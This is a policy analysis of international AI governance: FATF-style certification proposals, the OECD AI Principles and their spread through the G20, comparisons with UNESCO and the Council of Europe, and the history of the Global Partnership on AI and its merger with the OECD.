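Ronald Pol's *Uncomfortable truths?* used the share of criminal money that authorities seize or confiscate as a stand-in for effectiveness against crime. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported the results as 0.1% to 3.3% in the countries surveyed. Pol's later *Anti-money laundering* (2020) put the worldwide effect at under 0.1% of criminal finances. According to the figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion.

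Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and the findings cannot be definitive. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites a UN estimate that $800 billion to $2 trillion is laundered each year, which is lower than the $3 trillion figure. Even so, $3 billion is still less than 0.4% of the lowest UN figure. FREE Policy Briefs reports a 2011 UN estimate that about 0.2% was seized.

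A bigger problem is that seizures do not measure deterrence. If the rules stop some people from committing a crime, or make laundering so expensive that it no longer pays, there is nothing to seize. Nobody has a good estimate of how much laundering would have happened without the rules. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, describes how little meaningful data there is. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also accept that the effect is hard to measure, but think the system "seems far from effective".

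An experiment in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2014) gives more direct evidence on one of the rules, which requires firms that set up companies to establish who the real customer is. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and wrote to such firms around the world, asking for anonymity. Many firms did not follow the rule, and mentioning the FATF's rules in the request made no significant difference. Firms in the leading financial powers were among the worst offenders, so the countries that had written the rules were not reliably enforcing them at home.

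The rules have also been hard to reverse. Judge and Kashyap describe a system that grew through path dependence and became complicated and expensive. Al-Jarani's *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* examines how developing countries bear part of the cost of rules that they mostly did not write. According to The Regulatory Review, the US Treasury was preparing in 2026 to overhaul the American version. The FATF shows that a small group's text can spread to most of the world and last for decades without good evidence that it solves the problem.

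### The investment treaty that failed

OECD ministers launched talks on the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in May 1995 and hoped to finish in two years. The agreement would have required governments to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic ones and compensate them for expropriation, and it would have let investors take governments to international arbitration. The members planned to agree on a strict text among themselves and then invite other countries to sign it. The US government in particular expected a stricter text from the OECD than from the WTO, where developing countries had a say.

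The negotiators missed their deadline in 1997 and another in April 1998, when ministers paused the talks for six months. France withdrew that October, and in December the OECD confirmed that the talks were over. The OECD then had 29 members, fewer than the number of countries in several successful rounds of trade talks.

France and Canada wanted to exempt culture from the treaty, and the EU wanted its members to be free to favour one another's investors. European governments also objected to the Helms-Burton Act, a 1996 US law that let US citizens sue foreign companies over property that Cuba had confiscated. The exceptions that OECD members proposed ran to hundreds of pages. OECD countries were already fairly open to one another's investors, so a treaty with that many exceptions offered businesses little that they did not already have.

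A public campaign also worked against the treaty. In early 1997 activists got hold of a draft and put it on the internet, and by the autumn about 600 organisations had signed a statement against it. They argued that companies would use arbitration to attack environmental and labour laws. A case brought in April 1997 helped them. The American company Ethyl used a similar clause in the North American Free Trade Agreement to claim about $250 million from Canada, which had restricted trade in a petrol additive Ethyl made. Canada settled the following year, paying $13 million and lifting the restriction.

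Most developing countries had no vote in the talks. A few outsiders, including Argentina, Brazil and Chile, attended as observers. When France withdrew, its prime minister, Lionel Jospin, said that any new talks should take place in the WTO, where developing countries had seats.

Disputes among the members were probably the main reason the negotiations failed. The excluded countries had no veto, and the government that withdrew was a founding member of the OECD. The negotiations were also behind schedule when the campaign was just starting. The campaign then made it politically harder for ministers to give up their exceptions for a treaty that had already lost much of its value.

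Exclusion also did some damage, because it gave the campaigners a good argument and kept out many of the countries whose markets investors most wanted to open. But including those countries would not necessarily have produced a treaty. WTO members later considered negotiating on investment but dropped the idea from their trade round in 2004, largely because developing countries opposed it.

The OECD members were attempting something harder than the FATF's founders had. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted less drug money in their banks, and the FATF's recommendations were soft law that each could implement in its own way, so they reached agreement quickly. The investment treaty would have been binding and needed ratification. It would also have limited governments' own policies and could have cost them large sums in arbitration, and like-minded states could not agree on it.

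### A certification scheme for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes adapting the FATF's approach, and similar arrangements in aviation and shipping, to govern AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and national regulators would supervise companies. The proposal covers only civilian AI because Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower.

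The scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for AI. These could require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, for example, or to run a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Regulators would adjust the numbers over time.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. A country that cannot afford its own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.
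3. Certified countries ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them. They can also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
4. After some lead time, the organisation could make these trade restrictions a condition of certification.

Under such a scheme, a carmaker that designed its cars with an AI model from an uncertified country could lose access to every certified market. This threat would be serious if most large markets took part.

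The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing another state usually also harms the state that does it, so each government hopes another will act. Under this step, a government that stopped enforcing the restrictions would risk losing its own certification and therefore its access to the other markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch. It could also collapse if one important market left, because the others would then have less to lose by leaving too.

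Trager and colleagues cite the FATF as evidence that such a scheme is feasible. By their figures, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add in a footnote that trends in money laundering are hard to assess, which makes it hard to judge the FATF's effectiveness. The rise in compliance shows that countries will change their laws under this kind of pressure, but an AI version might still fail to prevent accidents or misuse.

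They argue that a club of aligned countries could start sooner and share sensitive information more easily, but that other states would see it as less legitimate and might be less willing to comply. They therefore suggest working on a global agreement while also considering starting with a smaller group. Stricter rules among allies could exist alongside a global minimum.

Aviation suggests that a nearly universal body can write rules that a few large markets then enforce. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 members, sets safety standards and publishes audits of how well governments meet them. The US aviation regulator can ban the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the EU have related rules. The agency's founding treaty also came together quickly. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated it in about a month, although the Soviet Union stayed away.

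### What AI has in common with finance

A few countries produce most of the advanced chips and leading AI models, much as international banking depends on a few currencies and financial centres. Other countries want access to these chips and models, so a threat to withhold it can influence them. Limits on access to American models, an issue for the G7 in 2026, rely on the same dependence.

Governments could also have companies apply the rules, as they do with banks. In the proposal by Trager and colleagues, data centres would have to refuse to serve unlicensed AI developers and report customers who train frontier models. As with money laundering, weak rules in one country can create risks for all the others, which gives them a reason to care about its laws.

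The differences are large, though. Governments that are rivals in most things can still agree to fight drug gangs and terrorist financing, which helps explain how the FATF could admit China and Russia. (It suspended Russia in 2023 over the war in Ukraine.) Trager and colleagues expect the leading powers' interests to diverge more over AI. A country with a large market and its own AI developers, such as China, could refuse certification and offer its models to other countries that had also refused. It would have more alternatives than a country cut off from the main banking centres.

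AI is also harder to stop at a border. A bank transfer passes through institutions that record it, while anybody can copy a model once its files are public or stolen, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. It may be impossible to tell from a finished product which model helped to design it, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to cope with software. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that only one owner can hold at once.

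The FATF's reviewers mostly examine laws and the work of public authorities, but a serious inspection of an AI developer might reveal how it builds its models. A rival state could use inspections to learn this. Trager and colleagues leave inspections to national regulators for this reason, but they concede that even writing good standards may require secret knowledge. Other countries might then have to accept a standard without seeing the technical case for it. They would presumably be more willing to do this for an ally than for a rival, which gives a small group of similar states an advantage.

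The FATF's founders could also build on what banks already knew how to do, such as checking identities and keeping records. The AI proposal assumes governments will first agree on the risks and minimum standards. It would also need faster updating, since ten years between inspections is far too long for AI.

Finally, the FATF can tolerate a lot of failure. If a few countries ignore its rules, criminals launder more money there, but the rest of the system still works. With frontier AI, a single uncertified country with enough chips, or a certified one that did not enforce its laws, could cause the worst harms.

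## The OECD AI Principles of 2019

On 22 May 2019, OECD ministers adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. The OECD had earlier spent more than three years failing to agree on a binding investment treaty, but it finished this non-binding text in twelve months. The principles then spread mainly because other governments and lawmakers copied them, without inspections or blacklists like the FATF's.

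### How the OECD wrote them

The OECD began work on AI in 2016. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), its committee on digital policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in mid-March, and ministers adopted it about ten weeks later.

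The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group. Of these, 31 represented 23 countries and two came from the European Commission. The other 22 were business representatives, trade unionists, campaigners, engineers, academics and other invited experts.

By a rough count, nine of the expert group's 55 members worked for companies or represented the OECD's business advisory committee. They included staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI sent its policy director, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The group did only preparatory work, and governments approved the draft. Because the group reported as a whole, it is hard to tell how much the companies influenced particular sentences.

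The group's membership differed from the OECD's. Sixteen of the 36 countries then in the organisation had no delegate, including Italy, the only G7 country without one. Among non-members, Russia had two delegates, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had one each, and nobody represented China. The Emirates also hosted one of the meetings. A UNESCO official took part as an invited expert.

Six countries outside the OECD signed up to the principles at once: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. They and the 36 OECD members are the 42 countries in the title of AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). None of the six had a delegate in the expert group. Colombia and Costa Rica were already in the process of joining the OECD, and the other four wanted to join.

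### What governments agreed to

The Recommendation has five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and five recommendations for governments. In the current version, the principles are roughly as follows:

1. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. Those who build and run AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
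3. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone it harms should have enough information to challenge the result.
4. AI systems should be secure and safe throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse.
5. The organisations and people responsible for a system should be accountable for it, keep records that allow others to trace its decisions, and manage its risks systematically.

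The OECD AI Principles recommend that governments invest in AI research, support the necessary data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

Few governments would object to any of this, and the wording leaves them a lot of discretion. For example, developers should explain in plain language how a system reached its output, but only "where feasible and useful". The Recommendation bans no uses of AI and sets no technical thresholds or deadlines for companies. Its preamble also describes trustworthiness as something companies can compete on, so promoting the industry was one of its aims from the start.

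The United States supported the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios calling it "a historic step". The blog also cites as a precedent the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

### From the OECD to the G20

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019, three years after raising AI principles at Takamatsu. The group's trade and digital ministers met on 8 and 9 June, 17 days after the OECD adopted its text. Their statement committed them to a human-centred approach to AI, guided by principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI" (G20, 2019). They attached the principles as an annex and described them as non-binding. On 29 June, G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit (G20, 2019).

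The G20's endorsement added six countries to the 42 that had already accepted the principles: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The G20 annex repeats the OECD's principles almost word for word, including the reference to respecting human rights and "democratic values". China and Russia therefore accepted a text containing a phrase that OECD members use to distinguish themselves from governments like theirs.

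The G20 governments gave up very little by supporting the OECD principles in 2019. In the annex to their statement, they supported the five principles but only took note of the five recommendations to governments. A year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the G20's digital ministers supported both parts. Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies* reproduces their statement, in which each country promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities", a condition that almost any policy could meet.

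The G20's adoption still supports part of the case for small forums. Morin and colleagues had expected diverse bodies to build on what a like-minded group started, and the G20, a diverse body, did so within three weeks. But the quick agreement is weak evidence of whether the G20 would have accepted a text that imposed real duties.

### The definition of an AI system

The definition of an AI system has the clearest legal effect of anything in the Recommendation. Legislators have to define what a law on AI covers, and companies that sell in several countries would prefer a single definition. Governments gain little from using an unusual one, so the definition is close to the technical standards for which Koremenos and colleagues expected wide participation.

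The 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined" objectives. By 2023 this described chatbots and image generators poorly, because they produce text and pictures and nobody has fully written down their objectives. The committee approved a new definition on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November.

The EU and the Council of Europe then used the new version. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The main elements compare as follows:

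| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| What the outputs influence | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
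| Change after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | Systems may show adaptiveness | Systems vary in adaptiveness |

In a report to its ministers on how governments had used the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) counts both texts as having adopted its definition. But the influence went both ways. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, adapted the OECD's 2019 wording and added "content" to the list of outputs, two and a half years before the OECD did. The OECD explains the timing of its revision only by a "window of opportunity". The most likely reason is that EU lawmakers were about to agree on the AI Act, which they did in December 2023, and both sides wanted the definitions to match.

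In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition of AI almost word for word, including the reference to human-defined objectives. The statute did not change when the OECD later revised its definition. Laws aligned by copying a definition can therefore diverge when the original is revised.

The definition determines which systems a law covers, but not what their developers must do. The AI Act's banned practices, duties for high-risk systems and fines came from the EU's own legislative process and have no equivalent in the OECD's text.

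The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires governments that ratify it to make sure AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to provide remedies when a system violates someone's rights. These duties apply fully to public authorities, but each government can choose whether to apply them directly to private companies or take other measures to the same end. National security is exempt. The treaty has more legal force than the OECD Recommendation, but it leaves governments considerable freedom in how they regulate the companies that develop frontier AI.

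### The 2024 revision and the number of adherents

OECD ministers revised the rest of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. They added references to disinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This provision is the most relevant change for frontier AI, though the text contains no method for testing whether a shutdown mechanism works.

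Governments must now review the text within five years of a revision, and at least every ten years after that. The OECD has so far moved faster than required, revising the text twice in its first five years.

The number of adherents has grown slowly. By December 2023 there were 46: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. With the EU, the total was 47 when the OECD (2024) announced the revision. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia had become one of ten adherents from outside the organisation. That makes 48 in total if the ten include the EU, though an undated OECD page still gives 47. Some governments may have adhered in order to join the Global Partnership on AI, which is based on the principles.

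China, India and Russia have accepted the principles only through the G20. The number of formal adherents has grown by six since 2019, counting the EU, but most states have not formally adhered.

### Did the principles change what governments do?

Most of the evidence on implementation comes from the OECD, which has an interest in showing that the principles matter. In 2024 it reported that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. Only a few countries had a strategy in 2017. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported that their strategies drew on the principles, and Denmark and Ireland included the principles in guidelines for the public sector.

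Officials evidently read the text and found it useful, but it is less clear whether it changed what they did. Canada and China both published national AI strategies in 2017, before the principles existed, and China has never adhered to the Recommendation. Many governments wanted an AI strategy for economic reasons and would probably have written one without the principles.

The OECD also sent the adherents a questionnaire in December 2023. Most respondents thought the principles had helped, but some had trouble turning such general statements into practical measures. Several thought the principles were not enough to deal with AI's risks and that regulation was also needed. One wanted more work on whether the principles were effective against risks from frontier systems. Only seven governments answered the question about the main risks, so these replies may not represent the other adherents.

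Outside research is more critical. Aaronson (2023), in *Building Trust in AI*, examined the policies that governments had reported to the OECD's online database. By August 2022, 61 countries and the EU had listed 814 initiatives, about 30 of them blank and four duplicated. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48. Aaronson's executive summary describes what happened when the researchers looked for these evaluations:

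| What they found | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| An actual evaluation | 4 |
| An evaluation in progress, with no method given | 3 |
| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| A report that did not assess results | 8 |
| A broken link | 3 |
| A government website without the evaluation | 2 |
| A document the researchers could not translate | 1 |

Some entries also did not match what governments had published at home. For example, Aaronson found no evidence of some of the public consultations that governments had listed. Russia, which had accepted the principles through the G20, had reported nothing.

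OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and were too recent to evaluate properly. That is a reasonable defence for many of them, but Aaronson pointed out that some had started decades earlier. The OECD's own 2024 report described monitoring and evaluation as "still rare".

Better evaluations would not settle the matter either, because many of the initiatives are research grants, advisory bodies or plans, and a government can run all of them well while companies in its territory ignore the principles. In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the method for an index that will track implementation alongside national AI capabilities. The index should make countries easier to compare, but a country's score will not show what the principles caused.

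The FATF at least gave governments a reason to pass laws they might otherwise have delayed. The OECD's wording has spread, but there is little evidence so far that the principles changed how anyone develops AI.

### A wider body writes its own text

Comparing the OECD Principles with UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a rough test of whether a small forum is faster. Both texts are non-binding and deal with AI in general, and the two organisations worked on them within a few years of each other.

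| | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | May 2018 | November 2019 |
| Adoption | 22 May 2019 | 23 November 2021 |
| Time taken | 12 months | 24 months |
| States at adoption | 42 | 193 |
| Structure | 5 principles, 5 recommendations to governments | 4 values, 10 principles, 11 areas of policy |
| Definition of an AI system | Yes | No single definition |
| Uses it rejects by name | None | Social scoring and mass surveillance |

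UNESCO, with more than four times as many states, took twice as long as the OECD to produce its text. The OECD's text came out 30 months earlier, and more of that lead came from getting the issue onto the agenda early (18 months) than from negotiating quickly (12 months).

Even the 12 months are hard to attribute to the number of members. Only the General Conference can adopt a UNESCO recommendation, and it normally meets every two years. It ordered the text at one meeting and adopted it at the next, which is as fast as its ordinary timetable allows. Between the meetings, and during the pandemic, 24 experts wrote a draft, UNESCO consulted the public, and governments negotiated the wording in two online sessions in April and June 2021.

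The gap in negotiating time was smaller than the record of trade talks would have suggested. If extra members slowed these talks as much as Moser and Rose found for trade deals, going from the OECD's 36 members to UNESCO's 193 would nearly triple their length, assuming the chance of finishing stays constant over time. But trade deals are binding and much harder to negotiate than a statement of principles.

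UNESCO also had some advantages. Its drafters could read the OECD's text and many others, and one of its officials had sat on the OECD's expert group. The United States, which had the most advanced AI companies, left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023, so it had no part in the decision. Its presence might have prolonged the talks or weakened the text.

These two cases show that nearly every state in the world can agree on AI principles within two years, which is faster than critics of large negotiations might expect. They differ in too many ways to show how much time a small membership saves.

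The Council of Europe's convention suggests that making an agreement legally binding slows negotiations more than adding participants does. The organisation set up a committee to study a possible treaty in September 2019, two months before UNESCO's mandate, and adopted the convention in May 2024. Its 46 members negotiated with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and Japan. The group was much smaller than UNESCO's membership and its members were more alike, yet the process took more than four and a half years.

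#### The wider text asked for more

UNESCO's text, agreed by 193 states, is more specific than the OECD's principles in several places, although larger groups are usually expected to produce vaguer agreements. It states that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, or give AI systems legal personality, and that people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to these systems. It also has whole chapters on subjects that the OECD's text mentions briefly or leaves out, such as gender, culture, education, health and the environmental impact of AI.

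Part of the explanation is that a paragraph is easy to add to a non-binding text. A government that cares about indigenous languages can get them included, and other governments have little reason to object. This fits the conjecture by Koremenos and colleagues that more members make more trades possible, but the resulting texts tend to be long. UNESCO's text has more than 140 paragraphs, while the OECD's principles and recommendations fill about three pages.

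Every member of UNESCO, including China, accepted the sentence on mass surveillance, and none had to close a surveillance programme as a result. Strong wording in soft law is therefore poor evidence of depth, which depends on how much a government must change.

The OECD's text had a practical advantage over UNESCO's because it defined AI, and lawmakers needed a definition. UNESCO decided against a single definition because any definition would have to change as the technology did. That worry was sensible, since the OECD had to rewrite its own definition after four years. Still, having a definition may explain more of the OECD's influence than speed does, because the EU and the Council of Europe adopted their texts well after UNESCO's came out and still used the OECD's wording.

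### Did outsiders have a real choice?

States outside the OECD could object that it offered them a finished text. The first six non-members to sign had no delegates in the expert group, and of the six countries that the G20 added, only Russia had any. The G20 ministers also met so soon after the OECD adopted its text that they had little time to renegotiate it.

Countries outside the OECD were not forced to accept its principles. India and China joined the G20 statement but have stayed out of the Recommendation itself. The G20 governments also chose weaker language for the recommendations to governments instead of simply approving the OECD's text. Taking part in the drafting did not determine who signed, since Russia and the United Arab Emirates sat on the expert group but were not among the adherents in 2023, while Brazil and Argentina had no seats and signed on the first day.

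In 2023 the OECD asked adherents what needed updating in the principles, and its website credits them with the 2024 revision.

This reply is convincing about consent, except that all six of the first outside signatories wanted to join the OECD or were already in the process of joining. The OECD assesses candidates partly on whether they accept its existing instruments, so rejecting a new one could have counted against them. They were free to refuse, but they had more to lose by doing so than India or China did.

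Only OECD members can veto amendments to the principles, so Brazil and Egypt, which are not members, can suggest changes but cannot block them. This matters little to them while the principles are so general. It would matter much more if the OECD turned the principles into detailed standards and its members made access to their markets, chips or models depend on meeting them.

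## The Global Partnership on AI and its merger with the OECD

Canada and France began planning a permanent international body on AI a year before the OECD adopted its AI principles. The body they founded, GPAI, launched two years after planning began and operated as a separate organisation for four years before merging with the OECD's AI programme.

### A climate panel for AI

The plan first appeared in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which ministers from the two countries issued on 7 June, just before the Charlevoix summit. They called for an international study group of government officials, scientists, companies and civil society groups. It would have a small permanent staff and would need to be able to "work independently".

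By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Simonite explained in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020), a WIRED article, that the panel was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body that assesses climate research for governments and is open to every UN member. Canada and France copied its function but not its open membership, because they planned to set up the AI panel through the G7.

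The proposed mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was broad. The panel would analyse AI "in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports at its members' request. It would consider scientific progress, the economy, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. The mandate left open whether the experts would recommend policies or only supply governments with evidence, which later caused problems.

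In May 2019 Canada and France published a draft declaration for the panel. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), participants would commit to ten shared values, including human rights, openness and the protection of democratic institutions. Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest. The United States was the only other G7 country that had not. Canada and France planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August.

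### The American refusal

American officials objected to the panel as an institution. Their refusal to support it probably had little to do with the declaration's values, because six days after the declaration came out, the United States and the other OECD members adopted the OECD principles, which covered much of the same ground.

Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group could be "too heavy-handed", and she expected it to duplicate the OECD's work. France's digital minister, Cédric O, replied that there was "a common consensus but for one country" and that democracies needed common rules if they did not want Chinese methods of surveillance to spread.

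The leaders' text from Biarritz does not mention the panel. The leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", including by sharing research results and best practices and by "bringing together international artificial intelligence initiatives". Much of this wording closely follows the panel's proposed mandate, so the leaders kept the tasks but left out the body meant to carry them out. The *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020) records that the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gave all seven countries and the EU full marks for keeping the promise. The United States therefore scored as well as Canada and France on a promise that required no new institution.

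The American veto prevented the G7 from adopting the project, but the other six members could still have founded the panel themselves. By January 2020 they were meeting every two weeks with several other countries and hoped to launch it early that year. They did not launch it without the United States, presumably because a body meant to guide AI policy would have been much less useful without the country with most of the leading AI companies.

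### What brought the United States in

The United States held the G7 presidency in 2020, and on 28 May the group's technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership with American participation. A day earlier, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), the chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, had presented the partnership as a project of democratic countries at a time when authoritarian governments were using AI to violate rights. According to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, he accepted that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but thought this one mattered as a check on China.

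Kratsios said that American negotiators had worked to make clear that GPAI would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to Inquirer Technology's *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). This was a substantial concession, because GPAI's original mandate was to guide policy.

The most detailed history of GPAI is Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Its author, Andrew Wyckoff, directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation from July 2009 to July 2023, according to his CV, Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff* (2023). His profile on the think tank's website, Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*, adds that he oversaw the OECD's hosting of GPAI. He therefore knew the organisation from the inside, but he was also judging a merger in which his former employer took over most of the work. (The article also dates the Canadian and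 French G7 presidencies a year too early.)

Wyckoff writes that the United States joined GPAI partly to shape it and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The United States also supported putting the secretariat at the OECD and basing GPAI on the OECD principles, which it had already accepted. This would have addressed some of Parker's concern about duplication.

According to Wyckoff, American membership also led to the name change, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The timing does not quite fit this explanation, since Simonite was already using the new name in January 2020, more than four months before the United States joined. The founders may have changed it earlier in the hope of winning American support, which would be consistent with both accounts.

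GPAI launched formally on 15 June 2020. Its 15 founding members were the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. Of the founding countries, only India and Singapore were outside the OECD.

### Two centres and a secretariat

The founders divided the work between centres in Montreal and Paris, which supported the expert working groups, and a secretariat at the OECD, which handled meetings and administration. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* lists the future of work and the commercial use of AI as subjects for the Paris centre, which the French research institute Inria ran. The Montreal centre supported the other groups, on responsible AI and data governance. Japan later provided a third centre, in Tokyo.

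Members had to accept the values in the OECD Recommendation but did not have to adhere to the Recommendation itself. They could instead accept an annex to GPAI's terms of reference that repeated the Recommendation's principles word for word. India, Senegal and Serbia must have used this option, because none of them had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023.

Wyckoff identifies three problems with GPAI: control by the two founders, unstable funding and an unclear purpose.

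Canada and France had wanted to lead an independent institution, and accepted the OECD as a convenient legal home for it. Their centres oversaw the working groups, which did nearly all the substantive work. Other members and the OECD had no clear way to contribute, and many members came to feel that GPAI belonged to its two founders.

This arrangement also made the partnership hard to fund. Governments can pay dues to an international organisation, but it is very difficult for them to fund another government's research centre, so Canada and France each paid for their own. Byrd reports that Canada committed CAD 10 million over five years to the Montreal centre and that Quebec added CAD 5 million. Other governments could pay for the secretariat, but the founders had led them to expect small, voluntary or in-kind contributions in order to attract members. The shortage of reliable funding caused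 frequent staff turnover.

Wyckoff estimates that a new international body of this kind needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. By 2024 the contribution towards GPAI's secretariat was €54,000 per member. If all 29 members had paid it, the total would have been about €1.6 million, roughly a quarter to a third of Wyckoff's minimum. The national centres' budgets provided additional funding, but the other members did not control them.

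The dispute over purpose was probably the most damaging. Many experts joined because they expected to recommend policies and take part in international policymaking, as the 2018 mandate implied. The United States and some large European governments insisted that officials should make policy, in bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. They thought GPAI should only provide practical tools for carrying it out. The experts became frustrated, and Wyckoff writes of a "dearth of useful outputs".

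The concession that brought in the United States made this dispute more likely, because GPAI kept the panel's large network of experts but lost the policy role that had attracted many of them. Some European governments also opposed that role, so the United States was not solely responsible.

Meanwhile, the OECD was doing much of the practical work. It set up a network of AI experts in 2020, the year GPAI launched. Over the next few years, the network helped produce a system for classifying AI and helped define and track AI incidents. Parker was right that the two bodies duplicated work, even though both had offices at the OECD.

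GPAI had more success in recruiting countries. Its membership rose from 15 in 2020 to 29 in 2024, with new members including Argentina, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. Wyckoff calls this growth its most demonstrable success. Soon after the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, however, an article published by CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, concluded that GPAI, the OECD and the main UN candidates were not ready to govern AI globally or even regionally.

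### The merger

GPAI also had a legal deadline, because the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD under which the OECD hosted its secretariat was due to end in December 2023. The members tried and failed to negotiate a new agreement that year. They extended the old one to 30 June 2024 while they decided what to do.

According to GPAI (2024), a working group that began with 18 members met five times and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and find a secretariat outside the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the joint partnership in March. Ministers received the final text on 26 June and had until 28 June to respond, with silence counting as consent. President Macron and Prime Minister Trudeau had discussed GPAI privately at that month's G7 summit in Italy, according to Science|Business' *Two global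 AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024).

India, which was chairing GPAI, hosted the announcement in New Delhi on 3 July. The main changes were as follows:

| | GPAI, 2020–2024 | GPAI since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 15, rising to 29, including the EU | 44 countries at first, now 46, plus the EU |
| Oversight of expert work | Centres in Montreal and Paris | All members, through the Plenary |
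| Secretariat | Separate, with the OECD as host | Part of the OECD |
| Secretariat funding | €54,000 per member by 2024 | OECD budget, plus €20,000 a year from each non-OECD country |
| Text that new members accept | OECD Recommendation or the same principles in GPAI's own terms | OECD Recommendation |

The centres lost control over the work. They can still propose projects and have seats on the Steering Group, but they attend the Plenary only as observers. A project the Plenary has not approved cannot use the GPAI name, though it may use a related brand.

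The new rules put all members on an "equal footing", meaning that a country's OECD status does not affect its part in GPAI's decisions. Nationals of non-OECD countries were also to become eligible for secretariat jobs. Countries outside the OECD have shared the chair. India held it with Slovakia for the rest of 2024, and Singapore co-chaired the ministers' meeting with South Korea in February 2026.

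Members are less equal where GPAI depends on the OECD. The partnership approves its own budget, but that budget is part of the OECD's, which OECD members adopt. The eight GPAI members outside the OECD now pay €20,000 each a year, or €160,000 in total, and OECD countries supply most of the rest.

Science|Business described GPAI after the merger as "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which non-members could influence policy. Wyckoff argued that the two would be much stronger together because the merger offered steady funding and a direct route from expert work to OECD policy. Both descriptions are fair, since GPAI gained reliable support by giving up the independence that Canada and France had originally wanted.

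### Who has joined since

The increase from 29 members to 44 countries came almost entirely from the merger. The OECD countries that had not belonged to GPAI became members without having to apply.

Recruitment has been slow since then, and no country joined in 2025. At the announcement, officials had promised to look for new members, particularly low- and middle-income countries. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, said that Africa was a focus and that lower costs would help.

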